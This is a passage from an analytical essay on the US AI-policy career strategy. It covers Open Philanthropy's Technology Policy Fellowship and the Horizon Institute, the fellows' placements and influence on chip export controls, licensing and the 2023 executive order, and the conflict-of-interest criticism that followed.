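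Muehlhauser did not argue for these dates, and their range is so wide that they fit almost any career plan. Someone who started a 12-year route in 2021 would be ready in 2033, seven years before a crunch time that began in 2040 but six years after one that lasted from 2025 to 2027. He also warned that important decisions might come before the crunch time. He recommended that people who might want a career in US policy apply to Open Philanthropy's new fellowship, which was open to those who knew little about government.

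### The 2021 fellowship

In the summer of 2021, Open Philanthropy announced its Technology Policy Fellowship, which covered AI and biosecurity. Applications were due by 15 September. Muehlhauser told prospective applicants that much of the fellowship's value would come from starting people on careers that included some time in the US government. He did not expect it to sponsor visas, because many of the most influential government jobs require citizenship. Green-card holders could apply, though they might not be eligible for jobs that required a security clearance.

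The terms below come from Open Philanthropy's 2021 application page, and the numbers in the last column come from its list of the first fellows.

| Track | Usual background | First term | Longest term | Fellows in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive branch | Several years' work, expertise in the technology, preferably a graduate degree | 12 months | 24 months | 3 |
| Congress | Much the same, with a taste for fast, political work | 12 months | 24 months | 2 |
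| Think tank | Several years' research and writing, preferably a PhD or equivalent | 12 months | 24 months | 6 |
| Think tank, junior | Recent bachelor's or master's degree | 6 months | 12 months | 4 |

Applicants wrote three short pieces, according to the programme team, which posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as Technology Policy Fellowship. In a personal statement, they explained what they wanted from the fellowship and why they would suit it. In an essay of up to 500 words, they proposed one specific policy that the government should pursue today. In a statement of motivation, they described how their "interests and plans align with Open Philanthropy's goals".

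The essay question seems meant to test whether someone could think and write like a policy adviser. It would otherwise be a little surprising, since the funder could not agree with its own advisers on which policies would help. The statement of motivation shows how the programme differed from its models. The team expected fellows' daily experience to be much like that of AAAS and TechCongress fellows, but it particularly wanted people who shared Open Philanthropy's concern with the long-term effects of a few technologies. It gave more weight to communication and personality than to knowledge of government, which it thought it could teach fairly easily.

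Fellows bound for agencies and think tanks trained for about seven hours a week over eight weeks and spent one weekend in Washington. They could keep their jobs or continue their degrees during the training, and then had two months to find a host. Those bound for Congress trained full-time in Washington for three weeks with a partner organisation and had another three weeks to find an office. The programme introduced fellows to managers, commented on their writing and coached them for interviews, but hosts decided whom to take. Fellows who found no host had to leave the programme.

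Open Philanthropy expected nearly all finalists to find hosts. TechCongress had received seven offers for each of its fellows in 2020, and in 2019 the AAAS had 100 congressional offices interested in 30 fellows. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the page for the second round, reports that all 15 finalists of the first round found hosts. But accepting a specialist at someone else's expense does not show that an office would pay for one. Open Philanthropy's accounts of the first round do not give the number of applicants, so the success rate among applicants is unknown.

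The first cohort cost $2,869,940, according to Open Philanthropy, or about $191,000 per fellow. The total included grants to fellows and some hosts, and the cost of running the programme. In the second round, a full fellow received $105,000 a year and a junior fellow $70,000, plus up to $21,000 for health care, relocation and training. At those rates, a full year for 11 full fellows and 4 junior fellows would have cost at most $1.75 million, leaving more than $1.1 million of the first cohort's total for renewals, hosts and administration.

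Open Philanthropy lists ten of the 15 as AI fellows and five as biosecurity fellows. Seven of the ten AI fellows went to think tanks, including one to CSET. Only three went into government, although the strategy was meant to put informed people there. Lisa Einstein joined the federal cybersecurity agency, Max Katz joined Senator Martin Heinrich's office, and Julia Pan joined a Senate subcommittee on space and science.

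### How the programme became Horizon

Zwetsloot ran the fellowship independently, but Open Philanthropy incubated it because he had no non-profit of his own and had never run one. After one cycle, he concluded that there were enough good candidates and enough offices that wanted them. The Horizon Institute for Public Service opened in 2022 with launch grants from Open Philanthropy, and Zwetsloot became its executive director. It spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation.

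Horizon kept the three stages of training, matching and placement. By 2023 the training lasted roughly ten weeks, mostly online and part-time. Fellows learned how policy is made, practised writing for officials and heard from people who had done the work. They could spend one year at a think tank and one in Congress or an agency, in either order. Starting at a think tank gave fellows time to meet officials before choosing an office. The two-year option also partly addressed the problem that few of the first AI fellows had gone straight into government.

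The process has changed little since. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, an advertisement on effectivealtruism.org, says that Horizon values attitude, abilities and knowledge over formal credentials, and that candidates can show subject knowledge through research projects or self-study as well as jobs. The funding directory Grantable lists written questions, interviews and short paid work tests among the steps. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) says that matching for the current round will take place in April and May 2027, and that most placements will start in the summer.

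Horizon pays its fellows, while the host directs their work. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the salary should be high enough for technical people to accept, but not so high that it attracts people who would refuse government pay afterwards. Rutgers University now lists the salary range as $78,000 to more than $190,000, depending on experience.

Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, reported more than 50 fellows and a 100% placement rate. The evaluators had interviewed several fellows and thought it was too early to judge the effect on their careers with confidence. The Binghamton page now gives a rate of "nearly 100%", so presumably at least one later fellow did not find a host.

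### How agencies borrow staff

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) is one legal way for an outside organisation to place an employee in a federal agency. It lets agencies borrow people from universities, state and local governments and some non-profits without the usual hiring process. Congress meant it mainly to strengthen state and local government, but within about five years federal agencies were using it to fill their own posts (Cui, Ho and colleagues, *Governing by Assignment*, 2024). In 2022 borrowed staff filled nearly one in eight full-time-equivalent positions at the National Science Foundation. President Biden's National AI Director was also on an IPA assignment, so agencies can use the Act to fill leadership posts too.

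The rules are in *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), part of the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). The person must have worked for at least 90 days in a career position at the lending organisation. A non-profit qualifies if the agency certifies that one of its main functions is to provide services such as advice, research or education to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The parties sign an agreement for up to two years, which they can extend by two more. Either side can end it at any time.

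The agency can pay all, some or none of the cost, according to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. The borrowed employee may lead a project but may not rate, reward or discipline federal staff. Conflict-of-interest law also bars her from matters in which her home organisation has a financial interest.

The 90-day rule would delay a fellow who had just joined an eligible organisation, and a fellow living on a personal grant would have no employer to lend her. This may be one reason Open Philanthropy paid some fellows directly and others through a think tank or partner, depending mainly on what the host required. OPM also tells agencies not to use the IPA to help people change careers, and not to offer borrowed staff permanent appointments. That is awkward for a programme meant to start people on government careers. A fellow on an IPA assignment would presumably have to leave it and win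 a permanent job through ordinary hiring.

The IPA does not cover most work in Congress. The regulation lists the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office among eligible employers and lets OPM add similar legislative agencies, but it does not mention the offices of members or committees. Fellows in those offices work under House and Senate rules. The two Senate fellows of 2022 therefore needed a different legal arrangement from the three in agencies, though the same funder supported all five.

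### A faster start at a lower rank

A fellow who applied in September 2021 could be working in Congress by February 2022, or in an agency or think tank by that summer. A year later she would have a reference, some contacts and a fair idea of whether she liked the work. Someone who entered law school in the autumn of 2022 would graduate in 2025, the first year of Muehlhauser's range. If helping to draft policy in a staff post counts as real influence, the subsidy cut the time needed to gain it from a decade or more to a year or two.

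Part of that gain came from choosing people who had already done much of the preparation. Katz had a doctorate in physics and, while working for the chip company NVIDIA, had helped the Department of Energy use its supercomputers. At least five of the 15 had already worked in or for federal agencies, including Joseph Keller, a former AAAS fellow at the National Science Foundation. The realistic option for a 22-year-old without such a background was a six-month junior fellowship, helping with research and organising events.

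Fellows also started well below decision-making posts. They researched, drafted, briefed and prepared hearings, and a supervisor decided what to use. A fellowship would have shortened only the beginning of an entrant's path to the Senior Executive Service, with most of it still ahead, though it might also have introduced her to officials who could help her advance faster.

The other drawback was reliance on Open Philanthropy. It was CSET's main funder, paid for the 2022 fellows, launched Horizon, and supported career advice for people interested in AI policy. A reader could follow advice it had helped fund, apply to its fellowship and end up at the think tank it funded. If it lost interest, or came under political attack as it later did, many posts would be at risk at the same time. The people in those posts had also been chosen in part for how well they agreed with Open Philanthropy's goals,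 so they were more likely to share its mistakes.

CSET also had smaller grants from the Hewlett Foundation and a network of universities. By 2023, Horizon had found other donors, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, and it refused money from anyone who seemed to want particular policy results. Zwetsloot said Open Philanthropy had always been "really hands-off", and that Horizon took no policy positions and taught none to its fellows. He also thought fellowships were too small to be a long-term solution, and that the government needed permanent expertise of its own.

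## What the placements amounted to by the end of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a few months after most of the first fellows had started work. Within a year, senators, company heads and the White House all wanted to act on AI. In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held the AI Insight Forum, a closed meeting of senators, researchers and technology executives, and on 30 October President Biden signed a long executive order on AI. Political scientists call this a policy window, a short period in which an issue has enough attention for new policy to pass. In 2017, Flynn had advised people to be in place before one opened.

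This window opened less than four years after 80,000 Hours made its case in January 2019. A graduate who entered law school that autumn would have been a junior agency lawyer for only a month or two when ChatGPT appeared. The slow route could hardly have produced results by December 2023, so it would be unfair to fault it for having none. But we can still ask who was in Washington when the attention came, how senior they were, and whether policy would have gone differently without them.

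### Veterans, recruits and fellows

Admirers and critics of the strategy tend to cite the same few prominent people, whose careers have little in common. The usual example is Matheny, who ran IARPA before founding CSET. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he held several senior White House roles between March 2021 and June 2022. He then became chief executive of RAND, a large research organisation that advises the government.

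Matheny's career suggests that a senior person who worries about AI can get a good deal done. But he was already senior when the 2019 article appeared, so a student reading it could not infer from his example that she would have any seniority by 2023. The same is true of most of CSET's founding leadership. These careers are evidence of what career capital is worth once someone has it, but the article's advice was a claim about what newcomers could acquire and how soon.

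A better test is the researchers who joined CSET or similar bodies in 2019 and 2020 and then moved into government. The most senior is Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's project on AI and cyber security. Matheny brought him into the White House in 2021 under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Georgetown paid his salary, and the government reimbursed the university each month. He later became the White House's special adviser on AI. Another CSET analyst, a specialist in the chip supply chain, joined the National Security Council staff in April 2021.

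Buchanan went from a new think tank to the White House in about two years, which is very fast. But he was already a scholar of cyber security and international conflict, and 80,000 Hours cites him as an authority on arms races in its own article. His case is good evidence that a think tank can lead quickly into government when a colleague joins first and recruits others, but weaker evidence that a beginner could have done the same.

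The fellows of 2022 and 2023 are the closest thing to a proper test of the strategy, because a programme chose, trained and placed them with it in mind. But many already had experience, and Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, told Politico that the programme does not screen for belief in the long-term risks behind the advice and that fellows' views on them differ.

### What became of the first fellows

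Open Philanthropy published the host and background of each of its 15 fellows of 2022, so they are also the easiest group to count.

| Host | AI fellows | Biosecurity fellows | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think tanks | 7, including 3 junior | 3, including 1 junior | Brookings, Carnegie and the Center for Health Security (two each); CSET, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (one each) |
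| Federal agencies | 1 | 2 | The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Pentagon's policy office, the Department of Health and Human Services |
| Congress | 2 | 0 | Senator Heinrich's office, a Senate Commerce subcommittee |

None of the 15 started in a senior post, and not all ten AI fellows worked day to day on the risks of advanced AI, the problem that motivated the 2019 article. The fellow at the Center for Democracy and Technology joined a project on equity in public technology, and the one at CSET worked on AI and cyber security. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows' subjects included auditing AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa and biotechnology research in Russia. These are respectable subjects, and work on them can build career capital.

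At least two of the 15 seem to have gone on to regular government jobs by the end of 2023. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee told Politico that the committee had hired its AI fellow full-time, presumably the person placed with its space and science subcommittee the year before. The fellow had worked largely on policy under the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes several provisions on AI research.

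The other is Lisa Einstein, who had been studying for two master's degrees at Stanford before her fellowship at CISA. According to CISA, she became its senior adviser for AI in 2023 and led its work on the subject. Axios' *CISA names first-ever chief AI officer* (2024) reported that the agency made her its first chief AI officer, a senior-level post, in August 2024. She had gone from fellow to senior official in about two years, although the promotion came seven months after the end of 2023. The post was new, so she didn't have to wait for anybody to retire from it. New fields produce such openings, and the SES averages are a poor guide to them because they describe long-established careers.

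Founders Pledge reported that every fellow who had completed Horizon's programme had stayed in policy or public service. That figure includes jobs at agencies and think tanks, so it isn't directly comparable with the figure for TechCongress, the older programme for technologists, which counts only jobs in Congress. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of its 130 fellows (27%) had become full-time congressional staff by December 2025. On this narrower measure, Horizon's 2022 cohort seems to have had one success out of two, which is too few for a meaningful comparison.

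At the end of the first year, Zwetsloot was modest about the results. The one concrete achievement he mentioned was that a fellow had helped run the health department's programme of free COVID tests and masks, in a new office that might otherwise have had trouble finding staff. He expected many other benefits to be "more nebulous and long-term".

### Against the target of 20

80,000 Hours had wanted at least 20 senior people in government with a background in advanced AI. By December 2023, Buchanan plainly qualified. Einstein, a senior adviser at an agency, might also have qualified, depending on how senior that post is, and so might the chip specialist, if still on the National Security Council staff. So among the recruits and fellows whose posts are clear, between one and three met the description. Matheny, who had been the most senior, had left government 18 months earlier. The true number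 may be higher, since other former CSET staff had gone to the White House and Congress, but it would have to be many times higher to reach 20.

Too few people had entered the field for any other result to be likely. The charity's estimate was based on 200 entrants, a tenth of whom would reach senior roles. CSET had more than 50 staff by 2021, and the fellowship had placed more than 50 people by the time Founders Pledge evaluated it. Together that makes about 100 entrants, or fewer after excluding people counted twice and CSET staff who never wanted a government job. At the same 10% rate, about ten would eventually become senior officials.

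In OPM's survey of new SES members, only about 7% had served in government for five years or less. If ten of the 100 entrants were eventually going to become senior, and 7% of those ten did so within five years, the expected number by the end of 2023 would be 0.7. One to three is slightly better than we would expect from a slow government career, partly because White House posts have no minimum length of service. The placements were roughly on schedule for a strategy that took decades, but the policy window came in the fourth year.

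### The chip export controls

A small number of people can still matter if they are in the right office. The best candidate for a large effect is a rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced on 7 October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. It restricted China's ability to buy certain high-end chips, build supercomputers and manufacture advanced chips. *A Seismic Shift*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), called it the most expansive export-control action in decades.

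People from CSET had publicly argued for something similar beforehand. Flynn, who had thought most policy proposals premature in 2017, recommended tighter controls on chip technology in a CSET brief in February 2020. That September, Matheny urged the House Budget Committee to support multilateral controls on the equipment needed to make advanced chips. The analyst who joined the National Security Council in April 2021 had made much the same case to the Senate the month before.

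The presence and intentions of CSET's people are well documented, but the evidence of their effect is weaker. Matheny left the White House about four months before the rule came out. He could have influenced its early stages, but his remark in October 2023 that RAND's work had "informed new export controls" presumably refers to that month's revision. Buchanan was still at the White House when the rule came out, and the Washington Examiner quotes the news site Semafor calling him "one of the key architects" of the chip restrictions. That is a journalist's judgement, quoted second-hand in an article that would have a weaker story if Buchanan had been unimportant, but it fits both his job and his interests.

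The 2022 fellows had no visible role in export controls. They had only just started, and none was at the Commerce Department or the National Security Council. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, one later fellow supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, another studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, and both received offers to continue in government.

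Some controls would very probably have come anyway. The first Trump administration had already used export rules against the Chinese company Huawei. Alan Estevez, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, told The Wire China in 2026 that the controls were necessary because AI would drive the future of military operations, a reason that doesn't depend on concern for humanity's long-term future. The National Security Commission on AI, led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, had urged the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips.

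The administration then went further than the commission's minimum. CSIS quotes Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, contrasting the new policy with the old "sliding scale", under which the United States had tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead. CSET's alumni may have affected how far the rule went, which equipment it covered and how early it came. It is hard to be more definite because CSET's analysts had spent three years explaining to officials the same military argument that Estevez gives, and we can't tell from his reasons whether they helped persuade people like him.

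Even a clear effect might not have been a good one. The controls may have slowed a rival with less concern for safety, or they may have convinced it that it was in a race, which 80,000 Hours had warned against starting by accident.

### Fellows in the Senate

By October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Horizon fellows were working for senators central to the chamber's work on AI. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators Schumer relied on for AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who was preparing a plan to license AI developers, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Photographs from inside the AI Insight Forum, which was closed to the press and public, showed at least two fellows, from the offices of Rounds and Heinrich.

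Politico asked each office what its fellow did. Heinrich's spokesperson said that the senator decided policy himself and that the fellow always worked under senior aides. Young's office said its fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had "limited involvement in AI policymaking" and was mainly helping with a national commission on biotechnology. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan, and Rounds's office did not reply.

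Spokespeople always say that the senator decides, so Heinrich's answer is weak evidence. Young's is more specific and, if accurate, means that only three of the four fellows worked on AI. Open Philanthropy had told applicants that fellows would draft legislation and explain technology to members, but that describes the job in general. Politico did not trace a clause of any bill to any of the four. The fellows had unusually good access for people so new to Congress, but what they did with it remains unclear.

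It is also uncertain whether the fellows increased senators' interest in AI. Heinrich already supported the Senate's AI caucus, and the 2022 fellow went to his office partly to help with it. Because fellows and offices chose each other, a senator's interest in AI may be more a reason for the placement than a result of it.

Without Horizon, these offices might have taken a technologist from elsewhere. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists fellows from the same year with Senators Alex Padilla, Bill Cassidy and Brian Schatz, working on subjects such as data privacy, health data and telecommunications. Philanthropists with other priorities were also paying for staff. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an article for the privacy group EPIC, describes how Eric Schmidt's philanthropic venture, Schmidt Futures, indirectly paid the salaries of people in the White House science office. The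 likely alternative to a Horizon fellow was therefore another subsidised expert, probably with less interest in catastrophic risk. How much difference this would have made depends on how far a junior aide can pursue her own priorities at work.

### The licensing proposal

Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND who had worked in the Biden White House with Matheny, tried to influence Congress more directly. On 19 April 2023 he emailed several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. He attached a detailed proposal to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems by requiring licences. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. A RAND spokesperson confirmed the email to Politico and explained that the document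 was not yet final.

Forty staffers is a lot for an unfinished memo, and Alstott could reach them because he knew whom to send it to. The 2019 advice was to build contacts like his, though he has more in common with the veterans than with the fellows. Later that year Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Republican, included licensing in a framework for AI legislation.

Still, licensing had better-known advocates. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called for it in May 2023 at a hearing of the subcommittee that Blumenthal and Hawley led. Matheny recommended it to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post, and so did Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank that Open Philanthropy had supported. If Alstott had never sent his memo, the two senators would still have heard the idea from Altman. The memo could have made their staff readier to accept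 the idea, or supplied details that a hearing doesn't, but nobody has shown that any of the framework came from the memo.

In September Alstott also testified to a Senate subcommittee about catastrophic risks, especially biological ones. Mitt Romney said the testimony of Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". This is some of the most direct evidence of persuasion in the record, since a senator attributes part of his alarm to a named witness. But Alstott was testifying in public, and "underscored" suggests that Romney was already frightened.

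By the end of 2023 Congress had not passed a licensing law, and people in the same circles disagreed about whether it should. Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, wrote in June that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought it would entrench the few companies able to comply. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden those companies and so help smaller ones. Muehlhauser had found in 2021 that his advisers could not agree on which policies would help, and licensing was still in dispute two years later, despite the extra attention.

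### The executive order of October 2023

Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) runs to 36 pages. Section 4, one of 13, covers safety and security. It directs the government's standards institute, NIST, to develop guidelines for safe AI and requires companies developing especially powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. The order was the most ambitious step the US government had yet taken on the risks of advanced AI, though President Trump later revoked it.

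RAND contributed to the executive order on AI, but accounts differ about how much. Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action" expected the following week. A RAND spokesperson told reporters that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. In December 2023 Politico reported that Alstott and colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked particularly on section 4. In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarised these reports in a letter to Matheny and concluded that RAND had apparently had an "outsized role" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

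Each of these people had a reason to exaggerate or play down RAND's role. A chief executive talking to his staff wants them to feel that their work matters, while a spokesperson facing accusations wants it to sound routine. Cruz was attacking the order and wanted to show that outsiders had written it. They all agree that RAND supplied recommendations and that the White House used at least some of them, which is more than anyone has established about the fellows in the Senate.

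Cruz also observed that the order contained all six policy recommendations Alstott had made to the Senate on 19 September. This would be stronger evidence of Alstott's influence if he had testified a year earlier, but he did so less than six weeks before the signing, when drafting must have been well advanced. Alstott may have put his ideas into the order, or he may have recommended what he already knew the White House intended to do. Both may also have drawn on proposals that had been circulating in Washington all year. Cruz evidently did not think he had the full story, since his first request in the letter was for RAND to explain its role in detail.

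The White House would have issued some kind of order even without RAND. In July 2023 it had obtained voluntary promises from leading AI companies to test their models before release and share information about risks, and the reporting rule made part of this mandatory. But RAND's drafts could have determined which models the rule covered and what companies had to disclose, details that matter a good deal to whether such a rule works. The White House was working fast on a technical subject, so it presumably welcomed a good draft from someone it knew.

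How strongly this supports the 2019 advice depends on who did the work. Matheny and Alstott already had White House experience. Buchanan, who had worked at CSET, could act on their suggestions as the White House's special adviser on AI. The fellows at RAND may have helped with research, but published accounts don't describe them as taking part in the drafting. The order is therefore good evidence for funding a think tank that employs well-connected former officials, but much weaker evidence for sending a 22-year-old to law school.

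### Too junior and too quiet

Someone who thinks the strategy misjudged its moment could say that after four years it had mostly produced assistants. When the public and Congress were finally listening, the people it had placed in government could not speak for themselves. A congressional aide speaks for a member, and an agency employee usually needs permission to talk to reporters. In Politico's article, spokespeople answer for the fellows, and no fellow is quoted. Alstott wanted even his own proposal kept out of public view.

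People outside government did most of the public arguing. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement warning of the "risk of extinction from AI", which people from leading AI companies signed. Open Philanthropy had given the centre $5.2 million in late 2022, nearly twice what it spent on the first cohort of fellows. The grant was not necessarily for the statement, but Open Philanthropy was evidently not relying only on people working quietly inside government.

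This complaint applies to fewer people than it seems to. Ten of the first 15 fellows went to think tanks, where researchers can publish under their own names. RAND's and CSET's leaders spoke freely, and Dewey Murdick, CSET's director, testified beside Alstott in September. Only the five fellows in Congress and the agencies had to stay quiet, and they were also the closest to decisions. A person can rarely have both access and the freedom to speak, and the 2019 article said little about what she gives up by choosing access.

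The published critics of 2023 and 2024 mostly complained that the network had too much influence. Politico quoted Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, as saying that its influence was "all kind of hidden". Raji called the network organised, homogeneous and much better coordinated than the civil-rights groups that wanted Congress to deal with bias, misinformation and privacy. Both feared that concern about remote dangers would crowd out concern about present ones. In 2024 Cruz made the same complaint about the network's influence from the right.

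These critics agree that insiders mattered, which counts against the view that the placements failed. But they inferred much of that influence from who funded whom and where people worked, and a network can be well placed without changing much. The critics also had a reason to describe the network as powerful, just as its supporters had a reason to call it modest when speaking to reporters and effective when speaking to donors.

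Venkatasubramanian also said there was a sense that "we get one shot" before Congress stops paying attention to a subject, and he worried that other people would use it up on science fiction. If he was right about Congress, it was also a bad year for people following the strategy to be junior, because the next chance might be a long way off.

The best reply is that offices short of expertise rely on whoever has some, whatever their rank. Supporters and critics both told Politico that the network had grown largely because Washington had so few staff who understood technology. Founders Pledge reports that less than 1% of new PhDs in AI go into government, and quotes Cruz saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. In an office where nobody else can explain how a model is trained, a fellow six months into the job may write the memo the senator reads before a hearing.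 Zwetsloot added that offices need their own experts "to not be overpowered by corporate lobbying".

This is plausible, and it is why the count of senior posts understates what the placements achieved. But a senator who relies on an aide to explain the technology may still take her policy from party leaders, donors or voters. The shortage was also greatest at the beginning, so being early was worth most before other groups arrived. After ChatGPT, companies and civil-society groups had strong reason to send their own people, and in late September 2023 several civil-society groups, including Public Citizen and the American Civil Liberties Union, held a briefing on Capitol Hill about AI and civil rights.

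### The people nobody counted

All of these figures cover only people who got in. Open Philanthropy's list names the fellows it chose, and Founders Pledge's figure for people who stayed in policy covers those who finished the programme. Neither includes someone who took a master's in security studies because of the 2019 article, applied to every fellowship and ended up in an unrelated job, or someone who lost a job offer while waiting for a security clearance. Such people have no reason to announce what happened, and no organisation keeps a list of them. Any success rate calculated from the published names therefore overstates the chances of someone deciding whether to start.

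TechCongress gives a rough idea of the missing part. Of its 130 fellows, 95 had not become congressional staff by the end of 2025, although the programme seemed to lead to that job and they had already won a competitive fellowship. Many presumably went to agencies, think tanks or back to better-paid jobs in industry, so they are not failures in any ordinary sense.

Some successes are missing too. Federal employees had told 80,000 Hours that they did good most often by stopping bad policies, and if an aide persuades her office to delete a clause, it never appears in a bill. Classified work leaves no public trace. These omissions make the placements look less effective than they were, and the missing failures make the career look safer than it was. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

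Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection would help with both. If those applicants had reached similar posts by 2023, the fellowship would have added little to the careers of people who were going into policy anyway. Open Philanthropy and Horizon presumably still have their names.

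## Late 2023 to 2026: funding ties, a new administration and lost posts

Years of preparation are useful only if the resulting career capital lasts until someone needs it. Between late 2023 and the end of 2026, the people who had prepared for work in US AI policy faced hostile publicity about their main funder, a change of president and deep cuts to the civil service. Technical knowledge and security clearances lasted better than jobs and titles, which disappeared quickly, and by mid-2026 the government was short of people with that knowledge and those clearances.

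### A conflict-of-interest complaint

The publicity began in October 2023 with Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article identified where the Horizon fellows worked and traced links between Open Philanthropy and two companies that new AI laws would affect, OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2016 Sam Altman of OpenAI led a $50 million investment in Asana, Dustin Moskovitz's software company, and the next year Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's four-member board, and his colleague Holden Karnofsky was married to the company's president.

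Tim Stretton directed work on congressional oversight at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. He said fellows in Congress should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, and should not draft laws or brief members on subjects where their backers could gain. He described the fellowship as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called that a conflict of interest.

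Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that Open Philanthropy had received no shares for its OpenAI grant and that Muehlhauser had no financial stake in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. These are good answers to a charge of profiteering, but Stretton also objected to funders with policy goals, which Open Philanthropy had. A funder that pays the aide who drafts a bill may influence the bill whether or not the funder profits from it.

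Federal agencies already apply a narrower rule to staff they borrow under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but it covers only the finances of the home organisation. A fellow's home organisation would be Horizon or a think tank, so the rule might not cover the donor funding that organisation. Stretton's version would cover the donor too, but it would also keep an AI specialist off AI policy. It might also end some older fellowships, since a scientific society that sends scientists to Congress has an interest in research budgets.

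David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked only for full disclosure of who was behind the fellows. He thought that paying them through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide the connection, and compared it to a pro-Israel lobby group using a supposedly independent foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

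Horizon listed fellows and their hosts on its website, so the placements were public. Its funding was less clear. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows since its first grant of nearly $3 million, because the number was still changing. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's funds came from Open Philanthropy. Skaggs's request was reasonable and easy to meet, and the replies about funding were weak.

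Zwetsloot said the programme did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or steer fellows to particular offices. Levine said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even when Horizon's founders were still its consultants. But in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, while also saying that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. By October 2023 the invitation was no longer on Horizon's page about the fellowship. Zwetsloot's denial may therefore be more accurate about Horizon in 2023 than about how the first fellows were chosen.

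Some researchers feared that long-term risks would draw attention away from present harms. In response, a spokesperson for RAND, a think tank that Open Philanthropy also funded, told Politico that analysts could discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. Analysts can, but Suresh Venkatasubramanian, one of the researchers, was worried about Congress, which has much less time for the subject.

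### Whether the association closed doors

Two years later, the Washington Examiner reported that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times what Horizon had spent in its first independent year. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from wealthy donors, had given millions more. Horizon replied that its donors and fellows spanned the ideological spectrum and that host offices directed the fellows' work.

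By the Washington Examiner's count, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had also recruited from the programme. Republicans therefore probably did not treat a link to effective altruism as disqualifying. However, the counts are running totals that include fellows placed before the Politico article, so they are not evidence of whether invitations became scarcer afterwards.

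Senator Jim Banks of Indiana was one of the Republicans who hosted a Horizon fellow. During the fellowship, his office joined Elizabeth Warren's in writing letters about the chipmaker NVIDIA's dealings with China. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. The Senate added it to its annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final law. Banks's office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. Many effective altruists support chip controls, but so do Republicans who see China as a military threat, and Banks did not need a fellow to persuade him. A fellow who agrees with her senator gets good access, but her work there doesn't show how much influence she would have if they disagreed.

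A person close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows disagreed about both export controls and effective altruism. Because this source was anonymous and friendly to the organisation, better evidence comes from the essays some fellows had published against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against burdensome regulation.

Horizon has also sought out conservatives. In 2026 it ran an AI policy workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. According to Horizon Institute for Public Service (2026), many attendees of earlier workshops went on to the think tank's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship or to Horizon's own programmes. The publicity seems to have done little lasting damage in Congress and at think tanks. The executive branch was a harder test because a new president decided who worked there after January 2025.

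### What the new president could undo

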